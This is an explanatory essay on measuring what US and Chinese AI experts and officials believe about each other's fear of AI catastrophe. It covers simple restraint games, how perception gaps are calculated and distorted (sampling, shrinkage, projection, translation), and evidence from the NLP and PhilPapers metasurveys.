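# Measuring what AI experts and officials believe about foreign counterparts' views of catastrophe risk

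## Beliefs about a rival's beliefs, and why they matter

The United States and China lead the world in developing advanced artificial intelligence. In both countries, scientists, company heads and officials have views on whether AI could lead to catastrophe (mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control). They also have beliefs about what their counterparts in the other country think. An adviser in either country who doubts that anyone on the other side takes the danger seriously will see little point in proposing a joint limit on AI development or responding to such a proposal, even if that doubt is mistaken.

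A *first-order belief* is what a person or group believes about the risk itself. A *second-order belief* is what they think another person or group believes about it. Suppose a Chinese official puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10%, and an American official guesses that the Chinese official's figure is 2%. The 10% is a first-order belief, the 2% is a second-order belief, and the difference between them is a *perception gap*. The American's guess is wrong whatever the true risk is, because it is a guess about what the Chinese official believes. The American also has a first-order belief, which might be 10% too, in which case the two officials agree without knowing it.

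### Worry, conduct and capability

People discussing whether China "takes AI risk seriously" tend to conflate three estimates: how worried the Chinese side is, what it will do, and how capable its AI systems are. An observer can get any one of these right and the other two wrong.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement to slow down together was very hard to get. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, read the exchange as a sign that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same. Meanwhile, both companies kept building, so an observer who judged their leaders' concern by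 their release schedules would have greatly underestimated it. It would also have been a mistake to infer from the leaders' words that the companies were slowing down.

A rival's AI capability is separate from its level of worry, and it is hard to judge. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and the tests for it are imprecise, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Capability also affects how a state acts on a given level of worry. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that must each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. In their model, pausing is sometimes a viable choice for a clear frontrunner, while the temptation to race is strongest when the two states are level. So an American official could judge Chinese concern correctly and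 still get Chinese policy wrong by misjudging how close the two countries were.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that mutual restraint is harder for firms to sustain when they hide their internal systems until deployment, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a longer lead before its rival reacts. They model profit-maximising firms but think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

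### Whose beliefs

"What China thinks" about AI risk is shorthand for what particular people in China think, and the same is true of America. Four groups matter most: researchers, who understand the technology best; company leaders, who decide what to train and when to release it; policy advisers, who relay arguments from the laboratories to government; and officials, who can commit a state to an agreement or refuse one.

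These groups can disagree sharply within one country. In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", meaning that developers should slow capability work so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that other heads of American AI firms soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. That same month President Trump proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote as part of the race narrative. A Chinese analyst assessing that month how worried "the Americans" were could have defended either of two opposite answers.

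Outsiders tend to miss divisions within a government. The political scientist Robert Jervis proposed in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) that governments see each other as more centralised and coordinated than they are. He also proposed that they mistake the foreign office's views for those of the whole government, because most of their information comes from there. In 1918, the Allies wrongly believed that Japan was ready to move into Siberia without American consent, because their ambassadors had talked mostly with the foreign minister, who belonged to a minority that favoured doing so. Anyone in either capital who reads the other's diplomatic statements on AI safety risks making the same mistake.

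The general public's views are at best a proxy for those of these four groups. Roussel and colleagues cite several polls as evidence that states increasingly see loss of control as damaging, including a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 61% of Americans said that AI poses risks to humanity. But they concede that concern among researchers and the public need not become policy, and the polls they cite are of Americans. A Chinese official could learn something from such a poll about the pressure on American politicians, but much less about what those politicians believe, and nothing about what they think their Chinese counterparts believe.

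### The restraint game

A small game shows why the estimate matters. Two sides each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to restrain their AI development or to race. The payoffs to one side, which are the same for the other, are:

| | The other side restrains | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is the best outcome for both sides. Racing while the other side holds back brings an advantage, but the danger remains, so it is worth a little less than mutual restraint. The worst outcome for a side is to hold back while the other races.

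Let *p* be the chance that the other side shows restraint. Restraint then brings 4*p* on average, and racing brings 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means when *p* is greater than two thirds.

Suppose the true chance is 80%. Restraint then has an expected payoff of 3.2 and racing 2.8, so a well-informed side restrains. A side that puts the chance at 50% expects 2.0 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so it races. If both sides make this mistake, each gets 2 instead of the 4 they would have got by both restraining, even though neither wanted a race and each chose sensibly given what it believed.

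The size of a mistake matters less than whether it moves a side's guess across the threshold between racing and restraint. A side that guesses 65% when the truth is 80% races because of a 15-point error, while one that guesses 70% when the truth is 95% still restrains despite being off by 25 points.

The two-thirds figure depends on these payoffs. If a side thinks that being left behind is much worse, say −4 instead of 0, holding back is its better choice only when the chance that the rival also holds back is above six sevenths, or about 86%. A side that correctly estimates that chance at 80% would then race. If the reward for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, so estimates of the rival no longer affect the decision.

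Whether beliefs about the rival matter thus depends on how dangerous the race looks, and more elaborate models give the same result. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, racing is the only equilibrium (a pattern of behavior that neither firm can gain by leaving on its own) when the risk of disaster is low, and restraint is the only equilibrium when the risk is high. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria, and what each firm expects of the other can determine which one occurs.

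### Why a worried rival may still race

Concern about catastrophe changes the game's payoffs. A rival that fears losing control of AI will value a lone lead less, so it may believe it is playing the game in the table above, while a rival that thinks the danger is imaginary may believe it is in a prisoner's dilemma. A side that learns its rival is worried knows which game the rival thinks it is in, but the rival still has to decide whether to trust its opponent, and it faces the same two-thirds threshold.

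Suppose a side is 90% sure that its rival is worried about catastrophe. It thinks a worried rival would have a 70% chance of showing restraint, and an unworried one a 10% chance. The overall chance of restraint is then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 64%. If the side will hold back only when that chance is at least two thirds, it will race even though it is nearly certain that its rival shares its fears.

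A model by Roussel and colleagues can be used to estimate how much worry would be enough to override this. In it, the winner of a race has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based loosely on expert surveys. A side that pauses avoids that danger if it wins, but is less likely to win against a rival that races. The model expresses the harm from losing control as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas imply that a state races if it puts that multiple below about 1.6 and pauses if it puts it above about 8.9, regardless of what it expects its rival to do. In between, it pauses only if it expects its rival to pause, so its beliefs about the rival's beliefs matter. A state that thinks losing control would be five times as bad as winning safely would be good is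 worried by most standards, but it would still race if it expected its rival to race. The model comes from a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it treats the harm as a single objective quantity. The preprint leaves to future work the case where the two sides hold different beliefs about the harm and are unsure of each other's beliefs.

Officials may also fear defeat more than catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues quote a passage by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. Such officials would still race despite giving alarming answers in a survey about AI risk.

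Good monitoring would reduce states' need to guess at each other's beliefs, but would not remove it. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh show that when each firm sees immediately that its rival has stopped, and both know that both are rational, neither develops the technology past a definite limit, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too. When detection is slow, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium. Trust also matters if each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is middling, both immediate stopping and endless racing are possible, and faster detection does not always help, because each firm is then tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Endless racing between two rational firms becomes unlikely only when trust is high.

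### Jervis on misperceived intentions

Jervis's 1968 research note defines a state's intentions as the ways it feels it will act in a wide range of future contingencies, and sets out fourteen hypotheses about misperception. Jervis argues that decision-makers fit new information into the image they already hold, and tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. When another state does something unwelcome, they attribute it to that state's own motives and often fail to see that it is acting out of fear of them. Since they are not hiding their own intentions, they assume that the other side reads them correctly. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025), a handbook chapter, describes a similar pattern over Taiwan, where Washington and Beijing each blame the other for worsening relations. Jervis does not attribute all such errors to stupidity, because evidence about intentions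 nearly always permits several readings. He observes that Churchill fitted each ambiguous fact about Hitler into his own theory just as Chamberlain did. He supports the hypotheses with laboratory psychology and diplomatic history, but his claim that false alarms outnumber the cases of statesmen lulled by an aggressor is an impression, not based on a count. That claim also concerns hostility, so it does not by itself predict that Americans underestimate how much Chinese officials fear an AI catastrophe, or the reverse.

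### Errors in either direction

Underestimating a rival's concern can prevent an agreement that both sides want. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* argues that states often fail to cooperate even when their preferences are compatible, because policy-makers draw wrong conclusions about the opponent's motives. Overestimating a rival's concern can produce misplaced trust. Jervis warns that governments that suddenly discover an important common interest tend to overestimate how much else they share. Rivals that discover a shared interest in avoiding an AI catastrophe could make the same mistake.

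A government might sincerely fear losing control of AI and still endanger its rivals by exploiting AI that it does control. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage through powerful AI and that alone knows whether it would use the advantage to violate its rival's sovereignty. The rival could judge that state's concern about catastrophe accurately and still not know whether it would do so.

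In the restraint game, a side that races out of mistaken distrust, against a rival that is certain to restrain, gets 3 instead of 4 and leaves the rival with 0 instead of 4. A side that restrains out of mistaken trust, against a rival that is certain to race, gets 0 instead of 2, while the rival gets 3 instead of 2. The side that errs loses twice as much from misplaced trust as from misplaced distrust, but misplaced distrust lowers the two sides' combined payoff far more. This fits a caveat Jervis attached to his own hypothesis: a government that knows it is prone to suspicion may still be right, by its own values, not to correct for it if wrongly believing a rival friendly would do enough harm.

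Mistaken distrust is also harder to correct than mistaken trust. A government that wrongly distrusts a rival may never find out, because its own racing can lead the rival to race too, whereas one that wrongly trusts will probably find out, perhaps too late, when the rival pulls ahead. Rendall and colleagues argue that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as though it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but that it may feel compelled to try if the idea that the two countries are racing becomes widely accepted. American officials would then see China racing and could easily conclude that Beijing had never been worried about catastrophe.

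## How a perception gap is calculated and what distorts it

To find out whether Americans misjudge how much their Chinese counterparts fear an AI catastrophe, or the reverse, a researcher needs four numbers: what each side believes about the risk, and what each side thinks the other believes. Suppose a survey asks AI experts in both countries whether losing control of advanced AI is a serious risk, and then asks what share of experts in the other country would say yes. The results, which are invented, are:

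| | Share who call the risk serious | Average guess of the other side's share |
|---|---|---|
| **American experts** | 50% | 25% |
| **Chinese experts** | 40% | 45% |

The *benchmark* is the other group's own answer, against which the researcher checks the guess. The formula is:

perception gap = average guess about the other group − the other group's own answer

The Americans' gap is 25 − 40, or −15 points. The Chinese experts' gap is 45 − 50, or −5 points. The minus signs mean that each side underestimates the other's concern.

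The real difference between the two sides is 50 − 40, or 10 points, and it is separate from either perception gap. Two groups can disagree widely and have no perception gap if each knows what the other believes. In the example, the Americans think the two sides are 25 points apart, so they exaggerate the disagreement. The Chinese experts also guess too low, but they are the less worried side, so they underestimate the disagreement, at 5 points. A survey of Americans alone would yield the 50% and the 25%, which show how far apart Americans think the two sides are but not whether they are right.

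### Sampling error

The actual share and the average guess both come from samples, so both have sampling error. With 100 randomly chosen Chinese respondents, the standard error of a 40% share is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or 4.9 points. If the guesses of 100 Americans have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of their average is 20/√100, or 2 points. The standard error of the gap is then √(4.9² + 2²), or 5.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 10 points either way. The Americans' true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −25 to −5, and the Chinese experts' true gap, estimated at −5, could easily be zero.

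Most of this error comes from the benchmark. Doubling the number of Americans who guess narrows the margin of error only from 10.4 points to 10.0, whereas doubling the number of Chinese experts who report their own views narrows it to 7.8. Researchers who recruit many Americans and a handful of Chinese experts will get a precise average guess but little idea whether it is right. Showing that one side misjudges the other more is even harder. The two gaps in the example differ by 10 points, but the margin of error on that difference is about 15.

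These margins assume random samples, but experts choose whether to answer surveys. If worried Chinese experts were twice as likely to reply as unworried ones, a true share of 40% would be measured as 57%, and the Americans' gap would appear to be −32 points instead of −15. A larger sample with the same pattern of replies would narrow the margin of error without correcting the bias.

### Shrinkage

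People who are unsure of a percentage tend to give an answer nearer the middle of the scale than the truth. This *shrinkage* can look like a mistaken belief about a particular group. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, model the average answer as a mixture of two things:

average guess = λ × truth + (1 − λ) × default

Here λ is the weight that people give to the answer they have worked out, and the default is the answer they would give without thinking. If the default is 50% and λ is one half, even people with no bias against anyone will guess 30% when the truth is 10%, and 70% when it is 90%.

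Shrinkage can make two groups seem to underestimate each other's concern on one question and overestimate it on the next. Suppose that 80% of experts in each country call loss of control a serious risk, but the typical expert puts its probability at only 5%. If each side's guesses fall halfway between the true figure and 50%, each will guess that 65% of the other side call the risk serious and that the other side's typical probability is 27.5%. A researcher who asked only the first question would report that both sides underestimate each other's concern by 15 points, while one who asked only the second would report that both overestimate it by 22.5 points.

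Enke and Graeber tested the idea in online experiments with more than 3,000 participants. In one task, a computer picked one of two bags of coloured balls and showed participants a few balls from it. Participants estimated the chance that the balls came from a particular bag, then stated how sure they were that the best possible estimate was within one percentage point of theirs. The less sure they were, the closer their estimates were to 50%. When the researchers made the problems harder, participants became less sure and the pull towards the middle grew stronger. An American guessing the views of Chinese officials has much less to go on than someone shown coloured balls, so the pull may well be strong in those guesses too.

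Shrinkage is strong when people estimate the sizes of social groups. Guay, Marghetis and colleagues analysed 100,170 estimates from 22 countries in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (2025) and found that shrinkage explained much of the systematic error. People made the same errors about groups with no political meaning, such as Americans who own a washing machine. YouGov found a similar pattern when it surveyed 3,906 Americans in spring 2025. They overestimated small groups and underestimated large ones, but their estimates of how many people have college degrees were an exception.

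Shrinkage does not explain all overestimation. Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, describe experiments in which participants saw a series of faces, 45% of them Black, and estimated the share at more than 50%. Shrinkage pulls estimates towards 50%, so it cannot push them past it. Kardosh and Sklar argue that minorities stand out in perception and memory, but accept that shrinkage probably contributes too. Chinese scientists who publicly warn about AI might stand out to Americans in the same way, but that is a guess, since the experiments used faces.

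In *Misperceptions About Others*, Bursztyn and Yang (2022) cover a wider range of subjects, reviewing 81 papers in which people estimated the opinions, traits or behaviour of others. If shrinkage towards the midpoint were the main problem, guesses should be more accurate when the truth is near the middle of the scale, but Bursztyn and Yang found no sign of this. Most errors were asymmetric, with many more people on one side of the truth than the other, and the asymmetry had little to do with where on the scale the truth lay. This is a looser test than that of Guay and colleagues because it pools very different questions. However, many of the guesses were about opinions, so they are closer to guesses about a rival's fear of AI than estimates of how many people own a washing machine are.

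Shrinkage towards 50% cannot explain the Americans' error in the invented survey. The true figure was 40%, so giving it and a 50% default equal weight would have produced a guess of 45%, but they guessed 25%. A default of 10% with the same weights would produce exactly 25%, and Enke and Graeber offer no theory of where defaults come from.

Researchers can estimate the pull instead of assuming it by asking the same respondents to guess several mundane facts about the same foreign group, such as the share who hold a doctorate or work in industry. They can then fit a straight line that predicts the guesses from the true answers. The line's slope estimates λ, and the line gives the expected guess on the risk question for people with no particular misconception about it. Only a departure from that line would be evidence of a mistaken belief about Chinese concern. Asking respondents how sure they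 are would also help. Carlson and Hill, in *Experimental Measurement of Misperception in Political Beliefs*, criticize the usual instruments for not separating uncertainty from inaccuracy, so they have their own subjects report beliefs as probabilities.

### Projection

A respondent who knows little about the other side may fall back on their own opinion instead of the middle of the scale. *Projection* means assuming that others believe what one believes oneself. To test for it, a researcher regresses each person's guess about the other side on that person's own answer:

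guess = α + β × own answer

A positive β means that more worried respondents tend to give higher estimates of the other side's worry. When the respondent's own answer is yes or no, β is the average guess of those who answered yes minus the average guess of those who answered no. Suppose half of the American experts call loss of control serious and guess that 35% of Chinese experts agree, while the other half guess 15%. The overall average is 25%, and β is 20 points. If the worried half guess 20% and the rest guess 30%, the average is still 25%, but β is −10 points. The perception gap is −15 points in both cases, although the worried Americans guess higher than the others in the first case and lower in the second.

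The second pattern is plausible. Bursztyn and Yang found 17 papers that recorded both people's own answers and their guesses about others' answers. People mostly thought that members of their own group resembled them, but their guesses about an opposing group were negatively correlated with their own answers. Much of the evidence about opposing groups comes from American Democrats and Republicans, so it may not apply to scientists in two countries, who may read the same papers and think of each other as colleagues.

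A positive β can result from sound reasoning. An American expert who knows nothing about Chinese experts' views can reasonably treat their own opinion, as that of one expert, as some evidence of what Chinese experts think. Bursztyn and Yang point out that what people believe about others can also shape their own views. An American who hears that leading Chinese scientists are alarmed may become more alarmed.

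β also does not measure accuracy. Ross, Greene and House (1977) point out in *The False Consensus Effect* that abusive and non-abusive parents might both underestimate how common child abuse is, but there would still be a false consensus effect if the abusive parents gave the higher estimate. Similarly, worried and unworried Americans could both underestimate Chinese concern while projecting their own views.

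Projection changes the size of the measured gap when the sample is unrepresentative. If the worried camp guesses 35% and the unworried camp 15%, the average guess will be 31% in a sample where 80% of the Americans are worried. The measured gap shrinks from −15 to −9 points, even though no one's beliefs have changed.

The difference between a person's guess and their own answer represents how far away the other side seems, but regressing that difference on their own answer gives a misleading measure of projection. Because the person's own answer is subtracted from the guess, the slope becomes β − 1, where β is the slope when the guess itself is the outcome. A sample with no projection (β = 0) will therefore show a strong negative relationship.

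### Choosing the right benchmark

The group whose views respondents guess has to be the same group surveyed for the benchmark. An American who reads "Chinese AI experts" may think of the senior scientists who sign international statements, while the benchmark comes from a survey of engineers. If 60% of the scientists and 30% of the engineers call loss of control a serious risk, a guess of 55% is 5 points too low for the first group and 25 points too high for the second. The question therefore has to define the group, for example as researchers at mainland Chinese institutions who have published at certain conferences in the past two years. It should also specify whether a Chinese citizen at an American laboratory counts.

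The guesses and the answers they are checked against also have to come from the same period. If a guess from October 2026 were compared with answers from 2024, the gap would combine misperception with two years of changing opinion.

Even when a survey reaches the right people at the right time, the benchmark is only what they say they believe. Bursztyn and Yang, like most of the literature, treat respondents' answers about themselves as the truth, but they warn that people may be more honest about others than about themselves when an opinion carries a stigma. Suppose that 50% of Chinese experts privately think loss of control is a serious risk but only 40% say so, perhaps because some give guarded answers in surveys. Americans who guess 45% would appear to overestimate Chinese concern by 5 points when they were actually underestimating it by 5.

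### Translating the question

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". An American expert might associate AI safety with preventing accidents or loss of control, and AI security with hackers, stolen models or national defence. A Chinese expert who reports great concern about AI *anquan* could mean any of these. If a researcher compares that answer with an American's guess about Chinese concern for AI "safety", the resulting gap may have nothing to do with loss of control.

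Even specialists have trouble matching AI risk terms across English and Chinese. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had researchers fluent in both languages read 44 American and Chinese documents in the original. Their English text calls the same report by the Chinese company Tencent both a "Safety and Security" report and a "Security and Safety" report. They were also unsure whether Chinese sources define "robustness" as the American standards agency does. The two countries' documents also categorize risks differently. CAICT, a Chinese state-linked think tank, put hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography, whereas American documents treated help with chemical weapons as a dangerous capability. The word "safety" is also politically loaded in the United States, and Siddiqui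 and colleagues note that the second Trump administration has avoided it. Some American officials might therefore react to the word rather than the risk it describes.

The standard check is back-translation. One translator puts the English question into Chinese, a second who has not seen the original puts it back into English, and the researchers compare the two English versions. This catches many mistakes but can miss a confusion between safety and security, because "safety" may become *anquan* and come back as "safety" even if most Chinese readers took it to mean security. A better question avoids the word and describes the event: an AI system acts against its developers' instructions, and nobody can shut it down. Researchers can also randomly assign bilingual experts the English or the Chinese version. If similar people answer the two versions differently, the wording is the cause.

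*Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023) found that even people who share a language often mean different things by the same word and are generally unaware of it. Across most levels of actual agreement, participants expected about two thirds of others to agree with their answers. American and Chinese experts who both say they worry about "catastrophe" may overestimate their agreement in the same way.

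### Averages that hide a split

Suppose half of Chinese experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and half put it at 45%. The average is 25%, though no expert gave that answer. Americans who guess 25% have a perception gap of zero even if they don't know that Chinese experts are split into two camps, one of which might support an agreement on AI while the other opposes it.

The average guess can also be accurate when the individual guesses are not. If half of the Americans guess that 5% of Chinese experts call loss of control serious, and the other half guess 75%, the average is 40%, which is exactly right in the invented survey, but every American is wrong by 35 points. Bursztyn and Yang avoid this problem by measuring the share of people whose guess falls within half a standard deviation of the truth. That share exceeded one half for only 20% of the beliefs they examined. They add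 that researchers may be more likely to publish a study when it finds a misperception, so people's beliefs could be more accurate than the published results suggest.

People can also misjudge the most common view when asked for it instead of the average. In *(Mis)estimation of the modal number of desired sexual partners* (2024), about 40% of the young men said they wanted one future partner, yet none guessed that one was the most common answer for men their age. In a second study, participants estimated the full distribution of answers. They still underestimated how many people wanted a single partner, but one was the most common choice when their estimates were averaged. Asking about the full distribution therefore revealed some knowledge that asking for the most common answer had missed.

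### What an adequate two-sided study would need

The American and Chinese samples have to match. Researchers could draw both from people who published at the same conferences, with a similar mix of fields, seniority and employers, and sample company leaders, policy advisers and officials separately. If answers varied as much as in the invented survey, about 220 respondents per country would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap. The same chance of detecting a 5-point gap would require nearly 900 per country. Few officials in either country work on AI, so researchers would have to try to reach most of them, and refusals would be a bigger worry than sampling error.

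Every respondent, in both countries, would answer the same back-translated questions about a described event and a fixed date:

1. What is the probability of this event?
2. What is the typical probability given by the corresponding group in the other country?
3. What percentage of that group would answer below 1%, from 1% to 10%, from 10% to 50%, and above 50%?
4. What is the typical probability given by your own group at home?
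5. How sure are you of each estimate?

Probabilities are better than labels such as "serious", because an American and a Chinese expert can both call a risk serious and mean very different chances. The third question can reveal whether respondents know about a split, and its answers should have to add up to 100%. YouGov noted in a 2022 article on Americans' misestimates of group sizes that people can misjudge more easily when a survey does not force such trade-offs. The fourth question can distinguish ignorance of foreigners from ignorance of other people in general. If Americans misjudge both their own colleagues and Chinese experts by 15 points, their problem is not specific to China. Some respondents should be asked about their own belief first and others about everyone else's first, in case earlier answers influence later ones. Rewards for accurate guesses could encourage respondents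 to take the task seriously.

Respondents in both countries should be surveyed within the same few weeks, and the survey should be repeated at regular intervals with the same wording. Results from a single wave can quickly become outdated. For example, Amodei's call in September 2026 to pace frontier AI development, and the support it drew from other company heads, could have changed both what Americans believed and what Chinese experts thought Americans believed. Detecting a 10-point change in the gap between two waves takes about 440 respondents per country in each wave if each wave uses a new sample, and fewer if the same people answer twice and their views are fairly stable.

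Publishing the first wave's results could change the answers in the second. Bursztyn and Yang found that telling people the truth about others generally corrects their guesses, and in about 40% of the studies it moved those guesses at least halfway to the right answer. Later waves should therefore ask respondents whether they have seen the earlier results, so that researchers can analyse the two groups separately.

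## Surveys that ask AI researchers to predict their colleagues' answers

In May and June 2022, a team based mainly at New York University and the University of Washington surveyed specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, about disputed questions in the field. The team asked for their opinions and for predictions of how their colleagues would answer, a combination called a *metasurvey*. The NLP Community Metasurvey included a question about AI catastrophe, so it shows how well one group of AI researchers judged each other's concern. It did not include questions about researchers in another country.

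### How the metasurvey worked

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the survey's instructions. Respondents read a statement and chose "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". There was no neutral option, but respondents could call the question ill-posed, say they knew too little, or decline to answer.

After each group of statements, respondents estimated what percentage of colleagues who took a side on each one would choose "agree" or "weakly agree". They picked one of five ranges: 0–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% or 80–100%. The instructions defined colleagues as people who had written at least two papers in the field's core publications in the previous three years.

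Michael and colleagues averaged the predictions by treating each range as its midpoint. For example, if 30% of respondents pick 20–40%, 50% pick 40–60%, and 20% pick 60–80%, the average prediction is 0.3 × 30 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.2 × 70, or 48%. If 36% of those who took a side actually agree, the perception gap is +12 points.

The ranges make the measurement coarse. If 36% agree and every respondent correctly picks 20–40%, the average prediction is the midpoint, 30%, and the group appears to underestimate agreement by 6 points. Gaps of up to 10 points can arise this way even when everyone is right.

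### Who answered

The survey drew 480 people, of whom 327 met the publication test. Michael and colleagues counted 6,323 authors who met it, so about 5% of those eligible responded. They advertised the survey on Twitter, on Slack, at a conference in Dublin and through the mailing list of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's professional body. They also wrote personally to 568 prolific authors and promised $10 to charity for each respondent. Twitter was the most common way respondents heard about the survey, at 37%, and about three quarters of respondents used it to follow the field.

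The survey asked where people lived, not their nationality, so a Chinese citizen at an American university counted as a US respondent. US residents made up 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL members, while residents of China made up 3% of respondents and 9% of members. The organizers noticed the imbalance while the survey was open, and one of them posted it on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service. They also emailed many of the most published authors, including many in Asia, but few people in Asia replied.

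Only about ten of the 327 respondents (3%) were Chinese NLP researchers. Even if they had been a random sample of that group, the margin of error on a 36% share would have been about 30 percentage points either way. Michael and colleagues decided not to reweight the results by region, partly because the few respondents from Asia were probably not typical.

The mix of respondents' countries affects the benchmark for judging predictions. When the survey asked whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, 61% of respondents in the United States agreed, compared with 31% in Europe. Overall, 51% agreed, and the average prediction was 49%. If only 35% of respondents had lived in the United States, and agreement rates inside and outside the country had stayed the same, overall agreement would have been roughly 46%. The average prediction would then have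 been slightly too high instead of slightly too low.

The sample's mix of employers may have caused a similar problem. Respondents underestimated, by more than 15 percentage points, the share of colleagues who thought private firms had too much influence over the field. But 73% of the sample worked in academia, where 82% held that view, compared with 58% in industry. Some respondents may have been predicting the views of a field with a larger share of industry researchers than the sample had.

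### Predictions and results

The conference version of the study, by Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023), gives the predicted and actual figures for all 32 agree-or-disagree statements. The first four rows below show the four statements on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and major risks. The survey's designers deliberately left AGI undefined and told respondents to use the definition they preferred.

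| Statement, in brief | Predicted agreement | Actual agreement | Perception gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% | −2 |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% | 0 |
| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% | −16 |
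| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% | +1 |
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 47% | 17% | +30 |
| NLP researchers should draw more on other relevant sciences | 53% | 82% | −29 |

The average prediction of colleagues' views on catastrophe was almost exactly right. The largest error in the survey was on scaling, where respondents thought nearly half the field held a view that few researchers held.

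Michael and colleagues conclude from the two AGI results that the field knows AGI is controversial. The evidence for that is weak, because a tendency to guess close to 50% would produce accurate averages on any question that splits people nearly evenly. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that this tendency could also explain why respondents expected more controversy on most questions than there was.

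Fitting a straight line to the 32 pairs of figures helps to separate this general pull from errors about particular topics:

predicted agreement ≈ 25 + 0.44 × actual agreement

For the statement about the Industrial Revolution, the line gives 57%, which is what respondents predicted, so their 16-point error needs no special explanation. For the statement about scaling, the line gives about 33%, which accounts for only about half of the 30-point error. Enthusiasts for scaling may have been disproportionately vocal. For the catastrophe statement, the line gives 41%, slightly above the actual prediction of 37%. Respondents seem to have had some idea that this was a minority view, though the 4-point difference is small and the line is only a rough fit.

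Respondents also rated their confidence in their own predictions. Those who were "completely confident" had the largest average error across all the questions, at 20.9 points, while those who were "slightly confident" had the smallest, at 18.5 points. An American adviser who is sure what Chinese experts think may be no better informed than one who is unsure.

### What the catastrophe question measured

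The catastrophe statement drew many complaints. Some respondents said they would have agreed if the comparison had been less extreme than nuclear war, so the 36% who agreed may not include everyone who was seriously worried. Respondents also had different events in mind. Some thought it absurd that anyone would give an AI the power to launch nuclear weapons, while others pointed out that a mistake by a minor warning system could be disastrous in a tense moment.

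"Plausible" is also ambiguous, since it can mean merely possible or fairly likely. In the sample, 23% thought a catastrophe was plausible but also expected NLP's future effect on the world to be good, which suggests that many of those who considered a catastrophe plausible did not think it likely.

Michael and colleagues argue that unclear wording affects predictions and answers equally, so comparing them is still meaningful. This is reasonable if respondents predict how colleagues will read the question as well as how they will answer it. The argument is weaker for comparisons between countries, where the two groups may read the question in different languages.

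The figures are also old, since the survey closed about five months before the release of ChatGPT. By 2023, Michael and colleagues were suggesting that opinions might have changed. NLP researchers could judge one another's concern about catastrophe fairly well on average in 2022, but the result is little evidence of whether they still can.

### Philosophers and conference authors

The NLP team borrowed the idea from philosophy. In late 2009, the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 1,972 faculty members at 99 leading departments to answer thirty philosophical questions, and 931 did. A companion survey asked people to estimate what percentage of that group favored each position. Only 216 members of the group took part. *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2013) attributes this to the greater mental effort the companion survey required.

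The average individual error was 14.8 points. On four of the thirty questions, the philosophers as a group were wrong about which view was most popular. For example, they expected 68% of those who took a side to think aesthetic value is subjective, but only 46% did. They also tended to underestimate support for their own views, by 2.5 points on average, and to overestimate support for opposing ones. Shrinkage towards the middle could explain this, since it makes majorities look smaller and most respondents hold majority views.

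In *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*, Bourget and Chalmers explain that they considered a prize for the most accurate respondent but decided against it because it might have encouraged people to guess when they had no idea. A survey about foreign officials would also have to choose whether to encourage guessing. If it lets people skip questions, the average will reflect only those who think they know the answer, and if it presses them to guess, shrinkage will probably be stronger.

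In 2016, the research group AI Impacts tried something similar while surveying about 1,600 authors from two machine-learning conferences. The survey covered when AI would be able to do various tasks, and topics such as safety research and intelligence explosions (runaway growth in AI capability). In *Metasurvey*, Grace (2016) invited the public to fill in a copy of the questionnaire by guessing the authors' median answers. The post was written before the survey results were out and contains no results on how accurate the guesses were. Unlike the NLP survey, this exercise let outsiders predict experts' answers, which is closer to what an American official does when estimating the views of Chinese scientists.

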